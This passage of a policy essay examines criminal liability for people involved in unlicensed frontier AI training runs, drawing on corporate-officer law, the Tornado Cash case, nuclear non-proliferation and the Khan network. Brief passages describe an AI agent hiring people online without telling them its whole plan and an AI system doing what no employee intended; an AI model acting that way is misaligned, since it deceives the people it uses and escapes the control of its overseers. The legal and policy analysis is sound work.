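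In *United States v. Park* (1975), Chief Justice Burger wrote that a job title alone wasn't enough to convict. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so. Park testified that he left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". But mostly the same people were responsible for sanitation in Philadelphia and Baltimore, so the earlier violations in Philadelphia had already given him a reason to doubt the system.

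The law doesn't require what is objectively impossible, so an officer can argue in his defense that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation. He has to produce some evidence of this, but the prosecutor must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it.

This defence would do little to help an AI company's chief executive who said that nobody knows how to control advanced models, because she could have prevented the violation by not training one. It might work if her board had overruled her, or if staff had started the training run without her knowledge and hidden it well. It would be weaker if warnings had failed to reach her because she had tolerated a bad system for reporting them.

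Prosecutors would need a new statute to use the rule this way, and it would be hard to reconcile with long sentences. Park paid $250 in total. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, over a sharp dissent. Imprisoning a manager for 20 years without proof that she knew anything would go much further, and American courts usually presume that serious crimes require a guilty mind unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

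International law has a related doctrine called superior responsibility. It applies to a superior who had effective control over subordinates, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Coco thinks it can cover superiors whose staff misuse AI. But an AI system isn't a subordinate in the legal sense, so the doctrine is hard to apply when the system does something no employee intended.

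### A scientist and a programmer

Modern cases against researchers and programmers are rare. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. It also sentenced one colleague to two years and gave another a suspended sentence of 18 months. The court convicted them of practising medicine illegally because they had no medical qualifications, had knowingly broken the rules and had forged ethics documents. These facts were much easier to prove than the long-term danger of editing embryos. Some scientists in the United States had known about the project beforehand, but the court convicted only the three men who had carried it out.

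The closest case involving software is that of Roman Storm, who co-founded Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency "mixer" that makes it hard to trace who sent money to whom. *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes evidence that the service moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. According to the prosecutors, Storm kept running the service after the FBI publicly named the hackers.

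On 6 August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors couldn't agree on two other charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions, each of which could have meant 20 years, according to The Record. Storm then asked the judge to overturn the conviction. Prosecutors could retry him on the other two charges because a deadlock is not an acquittal.

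Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) sensibly advises developers of such services to ask a lawyer whether they need a licence, but the prosecutors didn't base their case on a missing licence. They said that Storm knowingly transmitted criminals' money, helped to pay for the infrastructure, promoted the service and profited from it. He and his co-founders took out more than $12 million. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that a programmer is guilty merely because criminals use code that he published.

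### Six people and one training run

The chief executive, the research lead and the safety researcher have all read the regulator's letter refusing the licence. The junior engineer has heard a rumour about it. The investor bought shares a year earlier, and the paper's author has never heard of the company. The table shows how each would probably fare if the law required purpose, required only knowledge, or used the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

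| Person | Purpose required | Knowledge enough | Power to prevent the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Research lead | Probably guilty | Guilty | Guilty if she could have halted it |
| Junior engineer | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| Safety researcher | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty | Depends on her authority |
| Investor | Not guilty | Not guilty | Depends on a seat on the board |
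| Author of the paper | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The *chief executive* is the simplest case because she is the main offender. She knew there was no licence and gave the order.

The *research lead* might say she only wanted to do good science. A jury could still infer that she wanted the run to happen, since designing it was her job and she had much to gain from its success.

The *junior engineer* is protected only while she doesn't know about the refusal. If the research lead tells her about it over lunch and she goes back to replacing chips, she is knowingly helping. A court following the Hamburg adviser's reasoning about Drosihn would acquit her because she couldn't have stopped the run, but a court that took the approach in Furchner's case might convict her. Resigning would end her contribution, but it wouldn't necessarily undo the help she had already given. Under the Model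 Penal Code, an accomplice can escape liability by giving the police timely warning before the crime takes place. A prosecutor would probably offer her immunity for her testimony.

The *safety researcher* is the hardest case. She is trying to make the model less dangerous, so she doesn't seem to have the purpose of helping the crime. But suppose the company needs her to approve the model before the next stage of training, and she does. She has knowingly helped the run to continue, and a good motive is no defence where knowledge is enough for liability. She could argue that an untested model would have been worse, but the prosecution would answer that she could have called the regulator.

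Convicting a safety researcher for working on an illegal training run might drive others to quit, leaving such runs to people who care less about safety. But a blanket exemption for safety work would be easy to abuse, because a company could relabel many of its engineers as safety researchers, and some research that makes models safer also makes them more useful. A legislature could instead protect anyone who tests an unlicensed model and promptly reports it. That protection would not cover researchers who stay silent because they hope to do more good from the inside.

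The *investor* would risk conviction if she sent the money after learning what it was for. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, which also bans reckless funding, an investor who ignored obvious warning signs could be guilty as a main offender. A large stake and a seat on the board weren't enough to convict the three IG Farben executives, but a director who knew about the run and had the votes to stop it would be at much greater risk.

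The *author* would not be liable under any of the tests, although her paper may have mattered more than anything the engineer did. This is because she published her method for everyone, with no particular crime in mind. The time that has passed doesn't protect her, since help given long before a crime can still count. If she later answered the research lead's emails and helped fix the run, knowing that it was illegal, she would be an accomplice.

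Most of the other contributors are in the same position as the author or the engineer. Krook discusses people whom an AI agent might hire online for small jobs without telling them the whole plan. English law treats someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime as an innocent agent, and a data labeller who does not know what the model is for would be innocent too.

### If everyone contributed, is anyone guilty?

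Some scholars think that AI involves too many people for this kind of sorting to work. Sachoulidou, in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, points out that many teams design, train and monitor a system, so it can be hard to single out the critical mistake. The system may also behave in ways that none of them could have foreseen. She would rather accept that sometimes nobody is responsible than convict people on an oversimplified account of what caused the harm. But she favours regulation over leaving the matter to existing law.

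Canato (2025) argues in *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that it is often unfeasible to hold individuals responsible for AI harm, and that proving guilt beyond reasonable doubt may be impossible. She prefers to share responsibility among everyone involved, through restorative justice, which emphasises dialogue and repairing the damage, and strict liability outside criminal law. That might suit an unfair decision by a hospital's software, but it is hard to see how it would work after mass deaths or stop a company that intended to go ahead regardless.

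The objection is strong when the crime depends on harm. In the July 2026 incident, one group may have weakened the safeguards, another may have built the test environment, and on-call staff let the test continue. Each decision might look defensible by itself. A court could find that the company was reckless without finding that any individual in it was.

The objection that too many people contribute to single anyone out is much weaker when the crime is starting an unlicensed training run, because somebody has to approve the budget and give the order. Sharing a crime also doesn't reduce each person's guilt. Coco describes an analyst who hides an AI targeting system's errors, an engineer who switches off its safeguards and a general who authorises the strike. If they are carrying out a common plan that is virtually certain to result in a crime, all three can be fully guilty of it.

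The objection is still strong when knowledge is scattered among employees. One team might know the size of the run, while another knows the legal limit. Some American courts have added together what different employees knew to convict a company, but that doesn't show that any one employee had a guilty mind. A legislature could require every developer to name an executive who must confirm in writing that each large run has a licence before it starts, so that she couldn't later say nobody had told her to check. Companies might give the job to someone too junior to stop anything, so the law would also have to require that whoever signs has the authority to cancel the run.

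## How does nuclear non-proliferation bind states, and how well has it worked?

Requiring an executive to confirm that a training run has a licence does nothing if her government wants an unlicensed run to go ahead. Nuclear weapons have posed this problem from the start, because governments build them. Governments have mainly responded by making promises to each other and letting international inspectors check whether some of those promises are kept.

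### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two groups. Nuclear-weapon states are those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Everyone else can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The main promises, in the text on the United Nations disarmament office's website (UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*), are these:

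- *Article I*: nuclear-weapon states won't give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them.
- *Article II*: non-nuclear-weapon states won't acquire or build nuclear weapons, or seek help to build them.
- *Article III*: non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear material. Other members may sell them nuclear material and specialised equipment only under the same condition.
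- *Article IV*: every member keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those who can will help others develop it.
- *Article VI*: every member will negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors in. In return, they get access to nuclear technology, the same commitment from their neighbours, and a promise in Article VI that the five recognised nuclear powers will work towards disarming. The disarmament promise is weaker because it has no deadline and nobody inspects compliance with it, whereas inspectors can check whether a country has diverted plutonium.

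Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member can leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and explain what the events were. The treaty gives no one the power to reject the explanation. A country can therefore build an enrichment plant legally, learn to run it under inspection, and then give notice.

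The treaty binds only states. It doesn't make it a crime for a physicist to build a bomb, and it doesn't deal directly with private smuggling networks, such as the one run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

### Counting plutonium

Safeguards work much like an audit. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure only 512 kg, then 8 kg is missing, the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

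Inspectors can't measure nuclear material perfectly. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. So they also seal containers, leave cameras running, and take dust samples to check for undeclared work.

Inspectors can also miss weapons work at sites a country has not declared. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and let inspectors visit its declared sites while running a large secret weapons programme elsewhere. The inspectors learned how large it was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them much stronger powers to search. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared places, but countries do not have to accept it.

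### North Korea, from declaration to bomb

North Korea shows what is supposed to happen when inspectors find a breach. It joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea submitted its declaration that May and inspections began. The inspectors soon found a mismatch between its declared plutonium and its nuclear waste, which suggested that it had plutonium it hadn't declared.

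The inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the head of the agency demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused that too. On 1 April the agency's board of 35 member states found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the matter to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply, but did not use its powers to impose sanctions or authorise force.

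By then North Korea had given notice that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, just before the three months' notice ran out. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor and plutonium plant in exchange for two modern power reactors, and inspectors stayed at the site to monitor the freeze. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme. That December North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty, and claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had used up the rest in 1993. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

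The inspectors did well here. They caught the discrepancy within months, and later monitored a freeze that stopped plutonium production at the site for eight years. Enforcement was the weak point. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare five international security arrangements to draw lessons for AI. They point out that the IAEA can't punish anyone and can only report to the Security Council, where any of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto a response.

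### Iran and the strikes of June 2025

An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before inspectors had found it. Inspections confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council later imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme and much closer monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran gradually stopped keeping to the limits as American sanctions tightened.

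On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had failed to credibly explain uranium particles at undeclared sites, some of which were part of a programme that had ended in the early 2000s. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution and 11 states abstained. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant.

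Inspectors planned to visit that plant the next day, but Israel started bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. The bombing made it harder for Iran to produce more, but left the rest of the world knowing much less about its existing stockpile.

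Diplomacy hasn't repaired this so far. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in September 2025, though Russia and China say the sanctions have no legal force. In November the IAEA's board passed another resolution, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume (Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025)). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and struck the Natanz enrichment site in March. In June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal, under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026)). Fighting resumed within days, and the 60-day period for negotiating a final agreement ended in August without one (Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026)).

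A week before that deal, the board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, that Iran had still not fixed its non-compliance. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) shows that a year after the original finding, the board had not yet decided when to send the Security Council the formal report that the agency's rules require. The board had referred North Korea to the Security Council on the same day it found the country in non-compliance.

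In September, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the treaty (PressTV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). They can point out that North Korea left, built the bomb and has not been attacked since, while Iran stayed in and was bombed. Supporters of the strikes would reply that Iran had been hiding things from inspectors for decades. Both points are true, but other governments may still reach the same conclusion as the Iranian lawmakers.

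### The record in numbers

In 1963, when only four countries had tested a nuclear weapon, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. At the start of 2026, nine countries had them: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea (Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*).

About 190 states, nearly every country, belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they didn't break it by building weapons. North Korea is the only state that has joined, left and built a bomb.

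South Africa secretly built six bombs while outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, dismantled them around 1990, and joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty probably wasn't the main reason it disarmed, since the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and apartheid was close to collapse. But joining gave South Africa a way to prove that the bombs were gone, because inspectors then went through its old production records to check that no weapons material was missing.

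Disarmament has gone less well than non-proliferation. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,187 now, but most of the fall came because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow agreed to reductions. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the number in military stockpiles rose by roughly 130 during 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

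Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which American diplomats insisted on keeping and Iran rejected. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

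That may be too pessimistic, because the members' obligations don't depend on a conference document. Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that such meetings shouldn't focus on regional issues. But members that can't agree on a sentence about Iran are also unlikely to agree on how to deal with the country.

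### How much credit does the treaty deserve?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty may not be the reason that nine states have nuclear weapons rather than the 25 once predicted. Countries that didn't want the bomb had little to lose by joining, so widespread compliance among members is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it seems.

Sceptics can explain much of the restraint without crediting the treaty. Bombs are expensive, and a country that starts building one may frighten its neighbours into doing the same. West Germany and Japan had American protection, so they needed their own weapons less. South Korea and Taiwan both explored building a bomb in the 1970s and backed down under heavy American pressure. Taiwan had already ratified the treaty by then. Force has mattered too. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Iraq's defeat in the 1991 war ended its programme.

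However, some of these explanations depend partly on the treaty. An ally has to learn about a secret programme before it can stop it, and inspections help with that. The treaty also makes a bomb more expensive, because members aren't supposed to sell nuclear equipment to a country that refuses safeguards. And some countries want the bomb only if a rival might get it. If two neighbours are both in this position, each would build one if it suspected the other, even though both would rather have no bombs than an arms race. A promise alone won't reassure them, but inspections might.

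Argentina and Brazil were roughly in this position. They wound down their rival nuclear programmes and set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, several years before either joined the treaty. This is good evidence that mutual inspection can help, but it also shows two governments can arrange it without a global agreement.

The treaty has probably influenced undecided countries most, and done much less to stop the few that were determined to build a bomb. An AI treaty might have the same weakness, which would be more serious if one determined government could cause a catastrophe on its own.

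### What AI has in common with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are easier to control through states because bombs need rare materials and special facilities, and because governments own the programmes. AI shares some of these features.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
| Large facilities | Reactors and enrichment plants, though some are easy to hide | Large data centres |
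| Few builders | Nine states | A small number of frontier developers |
| State ownership | Nearly always | Mostly private companies |
| Detectability | Traces of nuclear material can last for decades | Data centres are visible, but what they compute is not |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the file can copy a model |

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to plutonium, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and a large training run needs thousands of them. A chip capable of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of capacity, performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. Completing a training run of 10^26 operations in that time would take about 29,000 such chips. Including cooling, they might draw 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

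A site like that is hard to hide. In this respect, AI may be easier to monitor than nuclear weapons, because a small centrifuge plant can fit inside a warehouse and uses little power.

There are also few countries to persuade. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the United States and China, as the two leading AI powers, could borrow from the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear forces. A deal between two countries avoids the deadlock of needing everyone's consent, but it can collapse over an unrelated quarrel. Russia cited Western support for Ukraine when it suspended New START.

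### Where the comparison breaks down

Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether its chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to the computers or their records. Wasil and colleagues mention hardware that could automatically alert an international authority to unauthorised code, serving the same purpose as the seals and cameras in a nuclear plant. Inspectors would still have no equivalent of the uranium dust that revealed decades-old work in Iran. If a developer deleted its records, they might find no evidence of past training.

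A bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1968, but a limit on training computation has to keep falling as methods improve, which would give an AI agency more and more sites to inspect. Training also doesn't use up chips, so a company can use the same ones for a legal project and then an illegal one.

An even bigger difference is that AI models can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who steals it can make as many copies as they like, which they couldn't do with a stolen bomb. Freezing North Korea's reactor was useful even after some plutonium had gone missing, because it limited how many bombs the country could build. An AI freeze that starts after a dangerous model has leaked can't recover the model, but it could still limit the damage somewhat, because running many copies of a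 large model takes a lot of chips.

Governments would be making promises about private companies they don't run. The treaty banning chemical weapons may be a better guide than the nuclear treaty, since private companies make most of the world's chemicals. Wasil and colleagues explain that each member must set up a national authority and pass laws to ensure everyone in the country complies. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand an inspection at about 12 hours' notice. The suspected member can't refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's 41-member council can stop the inspection. On paper, this power is stronger than anything in the nuclear treaty, but no member is known to have used it.

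The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system, so the Soviet Union could join it and still run a secret programme that employed over 50,000 people. The programme came to light only when scientists defected. Members later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect companies' trade secrets and partly because it thought cheats could still hide their work. AI developers would probably raise the same objections, since an inspector who could check a training run properly might also learn how to copy it.

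Finally, AI is worth far more commercially than nuclear weapons ever were. A country that gives up the bomb can still have nuclear power, and Article IV promises help with it. Giving up frontier AI may mean losing the most useful models, because they could also be the most dangerous ones. Wasil and colleagues suggest sharing the benefits of safe AI to persuade countries to join. A member could let others use its models over the internet without handing them over, much as a country can sell its neighbour electricity without giving it a reactor. But the buyer would then depend on the seller not to cut off access, and Iran's experience after 2018 is a reason to doubt such promises.

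## What has weapons law done about individuals?

An American who privately builds a nuclear weapon can go to prison for life, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself doesn't make building one a crime. Many governments have criminalized private work on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and several international agreements now require them to. Arms control can therefore lead to criminal penalties for individuals as well as obligations for states. In 1946, more than twenty years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, diplomats had already discussed punishing individuals for nuclear violations.

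### Bernard Baruch's proposal

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan for controlling atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage all the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry and license the rest. The speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), calls for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Baruch said the UN could prescribe individual responsibility on the principles applied at Nuremberg, where the Allies were then trying Nazi leaders. He wanted states to treat these violations as "international crimes":

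- illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb
- illegally possessing or separating material for one
- seizing a plant that belonged to the authority or held its licence
- deliberately interfering with the authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one

The last of these closely resembles the proposed crime of training an AI model without a licence. It would have been easy to prove, because with enrichment reserved to the authority, anyone else's enrichment plant would have been illegal, whatever its owner planned to do with the uranium.

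But Baruch mentioned individual punishment only once, without naming a court or a sentence. He was mostly concerned with punishing governments, and he insisted that the five great powers should not be able to use their Security Council vetoes to block punishment for an atomic violation. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than the official American report on which he based his plan.

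The veto was one of the main reasons the plan failed. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately called Baruch's demand "unrealistic". Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have had no protection against a UN in which the United States had many more allies. The two sides also disagreed about who should disarm first. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before setting one up.

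The U.N. commission approved the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). It then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto. The two sides may never have been close to a deal. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister weren't convinced that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

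Gromyko's draft treaty also relied on criminal law. It declared violations a serious crime against humanity and gave each government six months to enact severe penalties. Baruch wanted an international body that could act against any country, but Gromyko would have let each government punish its own people, and weapons law has mostly followed Gromyko's approach.

### American weapons crimes

Seven weeks after Baruch's speech, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which banned private work on atomic weapons in the United States. The current ban, section 2122 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, covers anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon, or who makes, acquires or possesses one. It applies to Americans anywhere in the world and to foreigners who help them. The government's own weapons programme is exempt.

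Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum in their AI bill to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*, in Tom's Hardware, repeats the comparison. The table shows what American law provides.

| Conduct | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
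| Helping the nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons programme of a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism | Knowledge | Up to 20 years |
| Running a nuclear reactor without a licence | Wilfulness | Up to 10 years, or life if done to harm the United States or help a foreign country |
| Developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon | Knowledge | Any term, up to life |
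| Possessing a biological agent with no peaceful justification | Knowledge | Up to 10 years |
| Developing banned AI, under the bill | Recklessness | Up to 20 years |

Someone who builds a bomb faces at least 25 years in prison under section 2272 of the U.S. Code, which is more than the maximum under the AI bill, so the comparison is wrong in that case. Congress set this minimum in 2004. Before then, the usual maximum was ten years.

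The sponsors may have been thinking of section 832 of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code (2022), which covers people who help the weapons programmes of terrorists or of countries such as Iran and has a maximum sentence of exactly 20 years. But under that section helpers must act wilfully or knowingly, whereas recklessness is enough under the AI bill. The bill would therefore be easier to break than the bomb law, though its maximum sentence is lower.

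Reactor licensing is a better comparison for most AI companies, since they want a useful product rather than a weapon. The usual maximum prison sentence there is ten years. The same law makes directors, officers and employees of companies that build reactors or supply their parts personally liable if they knowingly and wilfully break the rules. The violation must have seriously impaired a basic component, or have been capable of doing so if undetected. This endangerment offence is aimed at company staff and carries up to two years in prison. Because engineers have already decided which components matter, a prosecutor doesn't have to estimate the probability of a meltdown.

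Long maximum sentences are also a poor guide to what defendants receive. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, offered to help Venezuela build a bomb. He was really talking to an undercover FBI agent. The charges against him included conspiring to develop an atomic weapon. He pleaded guilty to lesser charges, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to five years.

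### Agreements that require criminal laws

Several weapons treaties require governments to pass laws like these. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires each member to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory, but doesn't specify criminal penalties. The United States joined in 1975 and took another 15 years to pass its main biological weapons statute, now section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code.

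Article VII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, requiring each member to pass criminal legislation that also covers what its citizens do abroad (Meselson and Robinson, 2004). According to their paper, *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, only a minority of states had national laws against these weapons more than a decade after the treaty was completed.

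Copying a treaty's broad wording into criminal law can lead to odd prosecutions. In Pennsylvania, a microbiologist, Carol Anne Bond, smeared irritating chemicals on the door handle and mailbox of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman had a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because Congress hadn't clearly intended the law to cover a local assault. A national AI law that copied a treaty's ban on "dangerous AI systems" could easily lead to similar cases.

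Treaties bind only the states that join them. In April 2004, after the discovery of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. It requires states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit people and groups acting without a state's authority from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or from helping or financing such attempts. States must also control exports of related materials. The resolution doesn't set a minimum sentence, and it allows civil penalties for export violations.

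There is no official count of how many states have complied. A UN committee records which laws each country has passed, but it doesn't rule on whether they are adequate. By the early 2020s all but about ten of the UN's 193 members had sent it at least one report, but a government can report having very few relevant laws. Time (2011) found that many countries still hadn't passed the required legislation seven years after the resolution.

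The nuclear terrorism convention of 2005 is a suppression treaty, and more than 100 states have joined it. Members must make it a crime to possess radioactive material or a nuclear device while intending to kill or seriously injure people or cause major damage. They must also prosecute or extradite suspects found on their territory. The convention doesn't cover what a country's armed forces do as part of their official duties. It would probably not have covered most of Khan's suppliers either, since they sold equipment to governments and mainly wanted money.

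The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons goes further by banning the weapons for everyone. Article 5 requires members to use "penal sanctions", among other measures, to prevent and suppress banned activities by people under their control. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

A biologist who makes a weapon for her government is helping it break a treaty if it has joined the biological weapons ban, while a physicist who makes nuclear weapons for one of the nine nuclear-armed states is usually just doing her job. Most AI proposals would have to choose whether to prohibit work for governments too. A law that bans only private development of superintelligence leaves the government free to hire the same researchers and continue.

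### What the Khan network sold

Khan's network is the best test of these laws, because it operated in many countries and most of its members were businessmen and engineers. In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands on centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate the form needed for bombs. He copied the designs and went home to Pakistan in 1975. According to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA’s request*, the former Dutch prime minister Ruud Lubbers said American intelligence had asked the Dutch to leave Khan free so it could follow him and learn more.

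In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan in his absence to four years for espionage. An appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because he hadn't received a proper summons. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) reports that prosecutors gave up because nobody could serve him with a summons in Pakistan.

By then he was running Pakistan's enrichment programme, and later began selling the technology through a network. Iran Watch's *Abdul Qadeer Khan* lists centrifuge designs, components and some complete centrifuges among the network's sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network also sold uranium gas and a bomb design. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts. A workshop near Johannesburg built the pumps, valves and pipes to feed gas into 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

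In October 2003 Western governments diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts and searched it in an Italian port. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later and identified its suppliers to inspectors.

### What happened to its members

Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, estimate that the network had at least 50 key people. Most never faced trial. These are the outcomes for ten of the best known:

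| Person | Role | Country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Leader | Pakistan | Pardon, then about five years of house arrest |
| B. S. A. Tahir | Khan's deputy | Malaysia | About four years' detention without charge |
| Urs Tinner | Centrifuge parts | Switzerland | 50 months, already served |
| Marco Tinner | Parts and finances | Switzerland | 41 months, already served |
| Friedrich Tinner | Their father, an engineer | Switzerland | Two years, suspended |
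| Gotthard Lerch | Piping for Libya's plant | Germany | Five and a half years, of which he served about two |
| Gerhard Wisser | Organised the South African work | South Africa | 18 years, suspended, with three years' supervision |
| Daniel Geiges | Worked for Wisser | South Africa | 13 years, suspended |
| Johan Meyer | Owned the workshop | South Africa | No conviction, in return for evidence |
| Peter Griffin | Supplied equipment | Britain | No prosecution |

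By September 2011, according to Time, nobody from the network was in prison. Albright and Rietz note the irony that the Tinner brothers, who had helped the CIA expose the network, spent longer in prison than almost anyone else. The Tinners admitted knowingly helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme. An American who did the same today could face at least 25 years in prison.

The sentences were light partly because the law was weak. Much of what Tahir did was legal in Malaysia. British customs had approved Griffin's shipments, and he denied knowing that they were for enrichment. *3 Lessons From Switzerland's Weak Punishment of Nuclear Smugglers* (Wagner, 2025) describes a Swiss company that got government approval to export centrifuge components because the ban covered only complete centrifuges. A law that banned only finished AI models would have a similar gap.

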